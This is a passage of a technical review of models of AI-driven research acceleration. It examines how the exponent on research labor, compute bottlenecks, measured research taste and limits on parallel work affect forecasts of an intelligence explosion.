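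With Lifland's original settings, a taste-only singularity happened in 38% of simulations. Many of the others still reached superintelligence quickly, and the median time from an automated coder was five years. The duration was most sensitive to the rate at which AI research taste improves with effective compute. Six other parameters could also push it beyond about six and a half years:

- the amount of improvement needed to go from the best human researcher to AI that matches top experts in every field
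- the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024
- the gap in taste between median and top human researchers
- the slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute
- the speed-up from unlimited coding labor
- the research taste of the first automated coder

λ isn't among these seven parameters, nor among those that most affect when an automated coder arrives. It ranked third in Davidson's 2023 model, where it applied to all software and hardware research. Here it reduces only coding labor, whose contribution compute already limits.

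The AI Futures Project updated the model in August 2026. The changes it described include no new value for λ, but two of them affect takeoff speed. The model now simulates the training runs needed to put new algorithms to use, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland's median for the rate at which taste improves also rose, from 2.1 to 2.3, after he saw early results from a new evaluation of research taste. Brendan Halstead, another author, used 2.69, and Daniel Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 3.

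Halstead also tried to allow for unforeseen serial bottlenecks. He gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having to last at least six months, and noted that the model had until recently omitted the time for retraining. Unlike λ, a minimum duration limits how fast takeoff can go no matter how much labor a company has.

### Measuring research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the evaluation that influenced Lifland, came out in October. It tested how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results. It had eight AI research tasks, and each system got 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 chip. The system decided what to try, and the same separate coding agent carried out the experiments in every run. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, and compared each system with the best human attempt.

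A system that reaches the expert's score in half the chip time has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading systems had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores, regardless of how much chip time a system used, showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months, so recent systems have improved more in speed than in the quality of their final results.

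Jaffe and Sherburn then put their estimate into the AI Futures Model. They found that taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Kokotajlo's settings imply about eight points. The faster rate raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and brought the median arrival of superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028.

They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that the same rate applies to research at leading AI companies, and that skills the benchmark doesn't cover, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast. The tasks also have clear scores and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two systems fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.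 None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component. If further gains require original ideas, the trend may not last.

They also applied their estimate to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI's measured contribution to research productivity was too small to sustain an acceleration. Counting better taste as a second contribution makes progress self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI directs all of the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

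One of their experiments bears on the value of faster thinking when chips don't get faster. They made an earlier system, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until either it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It then needed about 28% less chip time to reach the same results, a 1.38-fold gain, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. AI researchers who think 50 times as fast could do far more thinking per experiment than this, but the result gives little reason to expect a 50-fold gain from the extra thinking.

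The distinction between speed and numbers also applies to experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste with one chip running one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time. They point out that a company can't get the same benefit by doubling its chips, because that only adds experiments to each round, while more time allows more rounds of learning. The AI Futures Model similarly discounts compute with an exponent of 0.65. A multiplier of 2 doubles research effort if it acts like twice as much time, but the throughput formula gives a gain of only 32% if it acts like twice as many chips. In that case, taste would double only about every 11 points on the capabilities index, slower than Kokotajlo already assumed, and the probability of a taste-only singularity would fall instead of rising. Leading companies run many experiments at once, and Jaffe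 and Sherburn think taste is probably improving even faster for parallel experiments than for the serial ones they measured, but they didn't test this.

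## When research also needs experiment compute

In a software-only takeoff, a company can use better software to run more AI researchers, but it gets no more chips for testing their ideas. How much λ matters then depends on whether extra labor can make up for the experiments the company lacks the compute to run.

### Three cases

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add compute to the research equation:

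growth rate of A = θ · F(K, L)^λ · A^(−β)

K is research compute, L is labor from people and AI systems, and θ is a constant. F combines K and L into a research input that doubles if both double. Because λ applies to all of F, doubling both labor and compute speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ. So λ covers duplicated experiments as well as duplicated thinking.

F has two parameters of its own, compute's share γ and the elasticity of substitution σ. At γ = 0.5, 1% more compute initially raises F by 0.5%. σ measures how easily labor can replace compute, and the condition for sustained acceleration depends on it. Whitfill and Wu write that condition with φ, which equals 1 − β.

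| σ | Condition for acceleration | The same condition in terms of β |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. Once labor is abundant, F grows in proportion to it, so the threshold is the same as in the model without compute.

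If σ is exactly 1, each 1% increase in labor raises F by (1 − γ)%, however scarce compute becomes. A chip shortage therefore permanently weakens the feedback loop but never stops progress. At γ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises F by only 41%.

If σ is below 1, even unlimited labor can raise F only to a fixed ceiling. When σ and γ are both 0.5, and labor and compute start with equal weight, the ceiling is twice the starting level. With F capped, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. λ doesn't affect this condition, because F raised to the power λ also stops growing. Whitfill and Wu find the condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

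When σ is 1, a modest change in λ can determine whether progress accelerates or slows. Suppose φ is 0.6 and γ is 0.5. Then φ + (1 − γ)λ is 1.1 at λ = 1, so progress accelerates, but 0.95 at λ = 0.7, so progress slows. The threshold is λ = 0.8.

Crossing the threshold at which successive doublings of A start to take longer makes less difference than one might expect. Each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before at λ = 1, and about 4% more at λ = 0.7. From the same starting pace, ten doublings take 1.7 times as long at λ = 0.7 as at λ = 1.

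This example also keeps φ at 0.6. If β instead falls in proportion to λ, which keeps r fixed, β drops from 0.4 to 0.28 and φ rises to 0.72. Then φ + (1 − γ)λ is 1.07, so progress still accelerates.

λ can affect the early part of a takeoff even when it doesn't affect the final outcome. With the same φ and γ but a σ of 0.89, progress at λ = 1 accelerates until labor has grown about 30-fold, and then slows. At λ = 0.7 it slows from the start.

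λ also determines how much the ceiling limits speed. If unlimited labor could raise F 20-fold, progress would become at most 20 times as fast at λ = 1, 8 times at λ = 0.7 and 2.5 times at λ = 0.3. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, λ applies only to coding labor, so the ceiling is the same at every λ.

### Estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If labor and compute are good substitutes, companies should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In the baseline estimate, σ is 2.58, so doubling the relative wage would raise compute per employee about sixfold.

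Their alternative estimate is based on the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and it gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

The two estimates disagree because only one accounts for the growth in the size of AI models. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which the baseline treats as substituting compute for staff. But companies were also training much larger models, so each near-frontier experiment needed more compute, and its price rose faster than wages even though the price of compute fell. On this view, companies bought more compute because their experiments required it.

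Neither estimate is convincing. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the baseline, but if it were the right model, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the result. For the alternative, they had no record of each company's research compute. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

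The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. Using the wrong ratio would bias σ only if the true ratio had changed over time.

The baseline estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. With data only from 2020 onward, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but when σ is below 1, as in the second case, the threshold doesn't depend on λ. The 27 observations, from only four companies, are too few to determine whether λ affects the threshold.

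AI could also change how much compute an experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems are no better than people at predicting from small experiments how a large model will behave. If each doubling of A instead let researchers learn the same amount from half the compute, the number of useful experiments would double along with the number of researchers, and so would F. The threshold would again be λ > β, even if labor couldn't replace experiments at all.

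### Telling λ apart from compute's share

A low λ and a high compute share γ both reduce the benefit of hiring more researchers. At σ = 1, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies the speed of progress by 2^((1−γ)λ), so many pairs of λ and γ fit the same observation. In the next table, doubling a company's researchers always makes progress 1.41 times as fast.

| λ | γ | Researchers doubled | Compute doubled | Both doubled |
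|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make in each of these three situations. If λ applies to labor and compute together, the managers' answer for doubling both gives λ directly. A randomized experiment that gave teams different amounts of labor and compute would be more reliable, but expensive. Either method would only measure the effect of changes of roughly the size tested, and a takeoff might involve a thousandfold increase in labor.

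Confusing λ with compute's share can lead a modeller to count the same obstacle twice. Suppose a company doubled its researchers without adding chips, and progress became 41% faster. A modeller might conclude that λ is 0.5 and then add a compute share of 0.5 to account for the shortage of chips, even though the 41% already reflects it. The model would then predict that a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 5.6 times as fast, when the observation implies 32 times.

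The same mistake can happen when someone borrows a number from another model, because published exponents cover different things.

| Model | What the exponent covers |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | λ applies to labor, and the model has no compute |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | λ applies to labor and experiment compute together |
| Whitfill and Wu | λ applies to labor and compute together, with separate values for γ and σ |
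| AI Futures Model | λ applies to coding labor only, and compute has its own exponent |
| Davidson and Houlden | They give λ and labor's share separately, but the simulation uses only their product, p |
| Kwa's model | One labor exponent covers both parallel losses and labor's limited share |

Kwa's labor exponent of 0.1 to 0.3 and Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3 already include a reduction for compute's share, so using either as λ in Whitfill and Wu's equation would apply that reduction twice.

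The results also depend on whether λ applies to labor alone or to labor and compute together. Suppose researchers, experiment compute and software efficiency have all tripled every year, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues assume, and that γ is 0.5. If λ applies to both inputs, the returns from labor alone are 0.5 at any λ, and progress slows once compute stops growing. If λ applies only to labor, as in Greenblatt's estimate, the returns are 0.5 at λ = 1 but 0.33 at λ = 0.5 and 0.23 at λ = 0.3, because compute accounts for more of the past progress when λ is lower.

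### Using growth rates to avoid choosing λ

Cunningham and colleagues calculate λ/β directly from growth rates, so they don't have to choose a value for λ. This gives a return to research of about 1. They don't test how their results change with λ.

They account for compute separately, by weighting each input by its share of research spending. A company that minimizes its costs will keep spending on an input until another dollar there achieves no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. If it spends two thirds of its budget on compute and one third on researchers, 1% more researchers should raise total research effort by a third of a percent. They then apply λ to total effort. If companies misjudge the value of their inputs, the spending shares will reflect those mistakes.

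Their conclusion that AI isn't yet improving research enough to sustain an acceleration depends more on these measurements than on λ. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1. To sustain an acceleration, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then need to raise research effort by only about 7%, instead of 15%. They roughly estimate that each point actually raises it by 9%.

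However, the 9% comes from a survey of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and research effort also includes compute. If labor accounts for a third of that effort, the gain falls to about 3%, which is too low even with the faster growth in efficiency.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test for an explosion as whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. This test is too easy to pass when compute is one of those inputs, because only labor keeps growing. At σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the return to all research inputs would have to exceed 2 rather than 1 for an explosion to occur.

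### When AI can do only some research tasks

Human labor can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can't yet do, and assumes that work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. Its σ, with a baseline of 0.61, describes substitution between tasks, not between labor and experiment compute. The model leaves out experiment compute, and its fixed supply of chips only runs AI researchers.

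Better software helps in two ways. It lets the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already do, which Tadepalli calls efficiency, and it increases the share of tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. This gives two returns:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

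An explosion requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but everything else has to wait for people. With 90% of tasks automated, even unlimited AI labor could raise research output only about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labor over more and more tasks.

λ multiplies both returns, so halving it while leaving everything else unchanged halves both. Tadepalli never chooses a value for λ, though, because he can calculate the returns from growth rates. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

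He estimates the capability returns at 3.45, based on how quickly AI has progressed to longer tasks and how much of research work consists of long tasks. For the share of long tasks, he relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took more than one hour would lower the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still enough.

Tadepalli then varied six inputs at random, but λ wasn't one of them. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, and the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurred, more than the other five inputs combined.

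Leaving λ out makes sense if AI researchers lose as much from parallel work as people do. If λ is 0.7 for people and 0.5 for AI researchers, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.76. If the same reduction is applied to his random draws, the efficiency returns would exceed 1 in about 27% of them instead of 56%. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, so it could occur in at most about 27% of the draws.

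Including experiment compute would make an even bigger difference. Tadepalli mentions a measure of past research inputs that gives compute about two thirds of the weight, and using it lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80. But if the supply of chips stays fixed, only labor can grow, and it has only about a third of the weight. The returns then fall to about 0.26 at an elasticity of 1 between labor and compute.

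### When compute can grow too

Compute stays fixed only if a takeoff is too fast for companies to buy many more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of industries in which research in one makes research in others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

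In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other industries leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's requirement for capability.

Tadepalli notes that their calibration implies 110% annual growth in the number of software researchers, while total staff at AI companies has grown by about 140% a year. If software progress had been steady, using the higher rate would lower the estimate of λ/β by about 15%.

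Cunningham and colleagues show that λ reduces two of the gains from better AI in a model of this kind. Better AI can speed up research directly, and it can bring in revenue that pays for more experiments. Both work by increasing research effort, which is why λ reduces them. But revenue can also pay for larger training runs and more data, which make AI more capable without any new research. λ doesn't reduce this last gain, so a low λ does less to prevent acceleration when much of the progress comes from larger training runs.

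## A ceiling on parallel work instead of a constant exponent

If λ is constant, doubling the research input speeds up research by the same percentage whether a team grows from 10 people to 20 or from 10 billion to 20 billion. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) argues that this can't hold for a workforce that grows as much as automation would allow. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks there is a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once. If so, whether progress accelerates depends partly on how fast the ceiling rises.

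### The robot factory

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to get a factory to produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably over several rounds.

With a constant λ, the research equation allows the factory to double its productivity in ten minutes if it has enough engineers. Suppose the existing engineers would double productivity in a year, which contains about 52,600 ten-minute periods. To double it in ten minutes, the factory would need 52,600 times as many engineers at λ = 1, 2.8 billion times as many at λ = 0.5, and about 5 quadrillion times as many at λ = 0.3. Lowering λ makes the required number more absurd, but some finite number of engineers is enough for any λ above zero.

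No factory will ever hire that many engineers, so the flaw hardly matters for human research. It matters more in takeoff models, where better software keeps enlarging the workforce. Chan and colleagues cite *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the longer paper behind Trammell's essay, when they warn that the usual equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labor. Those equations imply that infinite labor would produce infinite progress in finite time, which they consider impossible because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

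Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing. If 1% of a job has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole job more than 100 times as fast. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls this a hard upper bound, and gives physical systems and sequential decision making as examples of areas with inherently serial problems.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, that people with more processors can take on a bigger job instead of finishing the same job sooner. A company with more AI researchers could likewise test more ideas in each round. That gets around the limit only if a bigger round produces proportionally more progress. It might if the company were testing drugs for a thousand unrelated diseases. But improvements to one AI system have to work together, and researchers often need the last result to know what to try next.

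### The scarcer of two inputs

Parallelization technology is Trammell's term for the tools and methods that set the ceiling. They let researchers divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory's production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Another example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

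Effective research input is then the scarcer of two things: the raw input, R, and the amount that parallelization technology can absorb, written P here. A simple way to put this into the research equation is

growth rate of A = c · min(R, P)^λ · A^(−β)

where min(R, P) is the smaller of R and P. Below the ceiling, λ works as before. Above it, extra researchers add nothing.

Trammell's ceiling differs from a shortage of experiment compute, which a company can relieve by buying chips. The ceiling would stay the same even if researchers, chips and every other input doubled. In Whitfill and Wu's model, doubling all inputs always helps by the same percentage.

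The next table compares the two forms, using a ceiling of 100 times today's research input. The ceiling is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. λ is 0.5 in both forms until research input reaches the ceiling. The local exponent is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%.

| Researchers multiplied by | Pace with constant λ = 0.5 | Pace with a ceiling at 100 | Local exponent with the ceiling |
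|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | Falls from 0.5 to 0 |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 10 times | 0 |
| 100,000 | 316 times | 10 times | 0 |

No constant exponent reproduces the ceiling. Matching its result for 1,000 times as many researchers requires a λ of 0.33, but matching it for 100,000 times as many requires 0.2.

The ceiling also makes the value of λ matter less. When the workforce grows a thousandfold, the initial speed-up ranges from 4 at λ = 0.3 to 100 at λ = 1 with the ceiling, and from 8 to 1,000 without it.

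Research can progress faster with a ceiling than with a constant exponent. If work splits perfectly up to the ceiling, 1,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast, compared with 32 times in the table for a constant exponent of 0.5. The constant exponent gives faster progress only when the workforce has grown more than 10,000-fold.

Real limits probably set in more gradually. If 1% of research has to happen in sequence and the rest splits perfectly, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 9.2 for ten times as many researchers, 91 for 1,000 times as many and 99.9 for 100,000 times as many. The logarithmic curve in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* never levels off, but it becomes nearly flat. There, 100,000 times as many researchers make progress 9.6 times as fast, and doubling that pace would take a further 380,000-fold increase in researchers.

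### Three ways the ceiling could rise

Better tools raise the ceiling. Once engineers have better robots, for instance, they might be able to redesign and rebuild the factory much more quickly. Trammell therefore distinguishes three cases, according to how fast parallelization technology improves after AI takes over research:

- If it improves at least as fast as research input grows, the conventional result survives.
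- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

One way to make these cases exact is to suppose each 1% improvement in software raises the ceiling by κ% (kappa). In the simplest fully automated model, the same improvement raises research input by 1%, so the ceiling keeps up with input if κ is at least 1. If κ is below 1 and the ceiling already limits research, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(κλ−β), so progress accelerates only if κ is greater than 1/r. On this reading, keeping ahead of the frontier means the ceiling rises faster than the research input needed to hold the growth rate steady as ideas get harder to find.

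The table below uses λ = 0.5 and r = 2, with software that improved threefold a year before automation. Automation multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000, but the ceiling starts at 100 times the old research input. These numbers are again only illustrative.

| Rise in the ceiling when software doubles | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings | What happens to progress |
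|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (κ = 1) | 84% | 110 days | Accelerates as in the conventional model |
| 68% (κ = 0.75) | 92% | 154 days | Accelerates more slowly |
| 41% (κ = 0.5) | 100% | 230 days | Steady exponential growth |
| None (κ = 0) | 119% | 1.7 years | Slows down |

With no ceiling, the same ten doublings would take 35 days. They take three times as long even in the top row, because the ceiling reduces the initial speed-up from 32 to 10. The bottom row is worse than any of Trammell's three cases, but the doublings still take much less than the 6.3 years needed at the old pace.

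If r is 2, the middle case holds for any κ between 0.5 and 1. At Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, κ would have to be above 0.83, so a ceiling that rose by 0.8% for each 1% improvement in software would turn acceleration into a slowdown. When r is just above 1, then, a ceiling that lags only slightly behind software can prevent an explosion.

Whether the third row counts as an explosion depends on the definition. Tadepalli, whose model keeps λ constant, requires the growth rate to keep rising in the long run. By that standard the third row isn't an explosion, because its growth rate rises only temporarily, although software improves about a thousandfold in less than eight months.

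### Why past growth can't locate the ceiling

Trammell thinks parallelization technology (P) has usually improved fast enough to keep research input (R) the scarcer of the two. If so, min(R, P) has usually equaled R, and the historical record from those periods would look the same however far the ceiling P was above R.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the ceiling is either 3 or 10,000 times today's research input. Economists would get the same estimates of λ, β and r from past data in either case. But if automation multiplied the workforce by 1,000, progress would become 1.7 times as fast under the low ceiling and 32 times as fast under the high one.

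Forethought bases its case for an explosion on this kind of record, which Trammell considers informative but incomplete. With a fixed stock of chips, an r below 1 would rule out an explosion whether or not parallel work has a ceiling. If it does, an r above 1 isn't enough for an explosion, because the ceiling also has to rise quickly enough.

The record shows that the ceiling was at least as high as the research input people managed to use. It shows less about how fast the ceiling can rise. Chan and colleagues note that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold, while an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years. People had those decades to develop better tools and ways of organizing research, so their success doesn't show that anyone could raise the ceiling 100-fold in a year.

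### How high the ceiling might be for AI research

Trammell points out that no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. An AI model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters, for example, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. With today's technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they can choose better once they have seen earlier results.

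More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. The researchers also have to coordinate, and Trammell argues that only a finite number can work together productively at any moment.

AI systems may coordinate much better than people, since new copies can start with the same context and don't need years of training. Trammell therefore expects replacing people with AI could produce a large one-time jump in the ceiling. In the earlier example, a jump from 100 to 10,000 times today's research input would raise the maximum initial speed-up from 10 to 100. But if the workforce was already at the old ceiling and doubled every month, it would reach the new one in less than seven months. Coordination could improve further if AI systems learned to exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages. The time experiments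 take would then be a more important limit than coordination.

Copies of one AI system also tend to think alike, which Trammell considers a severe limitation today. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. AI systems are easier to modify than human brains, so he expects developers will eventually be able to build teams more varied than any human one. Until they do, the ceiling could be lower for AI researchers than for the same number of equally able people.

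Some gains from automation don't depend on having more researchers. Each AI system can become more capable, such as by developing better research taste, and a ceiling on parallel work doesn't directly limit that. AI systems also presumably won't leave to start rival companies, which some growth models imply would speed up progress a lot. The ceiling doesn't apply to ordinary production either. Robots that build more robots could make the economy grow explosively without any new technology because, unlike in research, making the same thing twice is useful.

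Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, cites Trammell's argument but derives a separate limit from the time it takes to build improvements into a new AI system. Suppose this takes half a year, and each improvement in AI's research ability leads to another that is 1.5 times as large. The effect of a small improvement then takes at least ten months to double, however much research happens in the meantime. Burtsev notes that limits on parallel work could take effect before this one.

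A delay of this kind limits how quickly research can speed up, while Trammell's ceiling limits how fast it can go with a given set of tools. A delay alone may therefore allow a very fast takeoff. In the most extreme of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent in 0.45 years, less than the half-year delay he assumes. Research is already so fast by then that AI gets there without another round of feedback. A low enough ceiling would prevent research from reaching that pace.

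Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, and he proposes experiments with growing teams of AI agents to find out how much the ceiling matters. The robot factory example is convincing evidence that there is a ceiling, but not of how high it is. If it were a million times today's research input, a thousandfold increase in researchers would still leave research input a factor of a thousand below it. Software would have to double about ten more times before the workforce reached the ceiling, so the ceiling wouldn't change how long those doublings took.

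## Evidence for the value of the exponent

Modellers have mostly chosen λ by judgment, with values ranging from 0.4 in *GATE* to 0.7 in Davidson's 2023 model. Measuring it directly would require research groups of different sizes to work on the same problem with the same tools. Such experiments were rarely practical before AI agents could do research, so economists had to infer λ from the history of whole fields.

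### The identification problem

With logarithms, the research equation becomes

log(growth rate of A) = constant + λ · log R − β · log A

Researchers can estimate λ and β separately from historical data only if research input and technology sometimes do not move together. They usually rise together, so the data give a good estimate of r but not of λ.

Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if log R and log A have a correlation of ρ, n observations distinguish the two exponents only about as well as n · (1 − ρ²) observations would without the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 observations are equivalent to about 19. The correlation in the US data is even higher, at 0.974.

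More years of steady growth therefore help very little in estimating λ, but a sudden change in the number of researchers would help more. If a field's workforce doubled in a year, before ideas had time to get much harder, we could infer λ from how much progress sped up. Funding booms are the closest real examples, but investors tend to come in just after a promising discovery, when progress might have sped up anyway.

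Estimates for whole economies range from about 0.2, in Sequeira and Neves's survey of published studies, to 1.33, in Erdil and colleagues' estimate for the United States. The US estimate is so imprecise that it is also consistent with 0.2.

### Estimates from software research

Erdil and colleagues also estimate λ for software, instead of assuming a value. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's platform for trying out changes, and output by converting gains in playing strength into savings in computation. They had 255 measurements from 2013 to 2024, and the amount of testing was much less closely correlated with progress than the number of researchers is with productivity in the US data.

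Their best fit has λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β at 0.48 (standard error 0.07). With that λ, doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by 31%. The usual 95% interval for λ runs from about 0.24 to 0.55, which includes the values in *GATE* and the AI Futures Model but not Davidson's 0.7.

The estimate of 0.39 is the most precise estimate of λ for any kind of software, but it is hard to apply to AI researchers. It describes the returns to running more experiments at once rather than adding researchers. The number of daily tests also grew only about tenfold over the period, far less than the workforce would grow in a takeoff.

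The direction of causation is also uncertain. If contributors ran more tests when they had promising ideas, the estimate is too high, and if they ran more when progress became difficult, it is too low. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but found none. They also warn that estimates of λ can change substantially with the assumed pattern of random variation in progress. That pattern is hard to choose for Stockfish, which improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

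Estimating r without λ can also be misleading, as it is for Stockfish. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its number of tests by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4, which is above the threshold for acceleration. The full fit gives 0.83, which is below it.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one measure of output, the average time software took to double in efficiency. They used the number of people publishing papers as the input.

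| Field | Period | Doubling time | Central estimate of λ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |

A single growth rate can't determine two exponents, so these estimates depend heavily on the prior, the range of values Erdil and colleagues treated as plausible before looking at the data. They gave λ and β the same wide prior, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7, so half of the prior probability for λ was above 1.

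The data then mostly constrained the ratio of λ to β. Where software improved faster than the number of authors grew, λ had to be larger than β, and part of that difference came from a higher estimate of λ. Of the four fields, solvers for logic problems have the highest r (3.5), the highest λ and the lowest β. All four ranges include nearly every value between 0.3 and 1, so they give no reason to prefer one value over another.

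### The estimate of 1.40

Chan and colleagues' worked example uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They got both values by averaging the central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in Ho and Whitfill's Epoch AI essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of papers in each field, taken from the OpenAlex database. (Chan and colleagues describe this measure as the number of authors, which would give a different growth rate if researchers now publish more papers each.) For output, they again had one average growth rate per field and assumed that progress had been steady. They chose wide priors, following Erdil and colleagues.

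Chan and colleagues report uncertainty only for r, with 90% ranges of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. The uncertainty about λ is probably much larger, as it is in the table above.

Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. A thousandfold increase would make it about 16,000 times as fast, so the average researcher would become 16 times as productive just from having more colleagues. That is hard to believe of a field that already has thousands of researchers, though something like it can happen in a very small field, where the first few newcomers build tools that everyone uses.

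In a note, Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic and say that the data are too limited to estimate the separate exponents well, though they hope that r is more reliable. The prior is one likely cause of the high estimate. If the prior had ruled out values above 1, the same growth rates would have produced a lower λ and a lower β.

Fast-growing compute also raises the estimate of r when a model counts only papers, and the method then converts part of that increase into a higher λ.

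Their alternative method compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of both OpenAI's staff and its computing budget between 2022 and 2025, weighting compute at about two thirds. It gives an r of about 0.96 but does not estimate λ.

### The origin of 0.4

Greenblatt called 0.4 about the harshest exponent he had heard of. He believed it came from studies of software engineering but didn't name any, so we can't tell from his remark what they measured or how large their teams were. The Stockfish estimate is almost the same and comes from a software project, but he didn't mention it.

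Even a well-measured exponent for software engineering might not apply to AI research. Engineers building a payroll system know roughly what to build and can divide the work in advance, which researchers often can't do. That would make λ lower for research. Studies of engineering also tend to measure how much software a team produces, which can rise much faster than the resulting progress.

### From more code to faster progress

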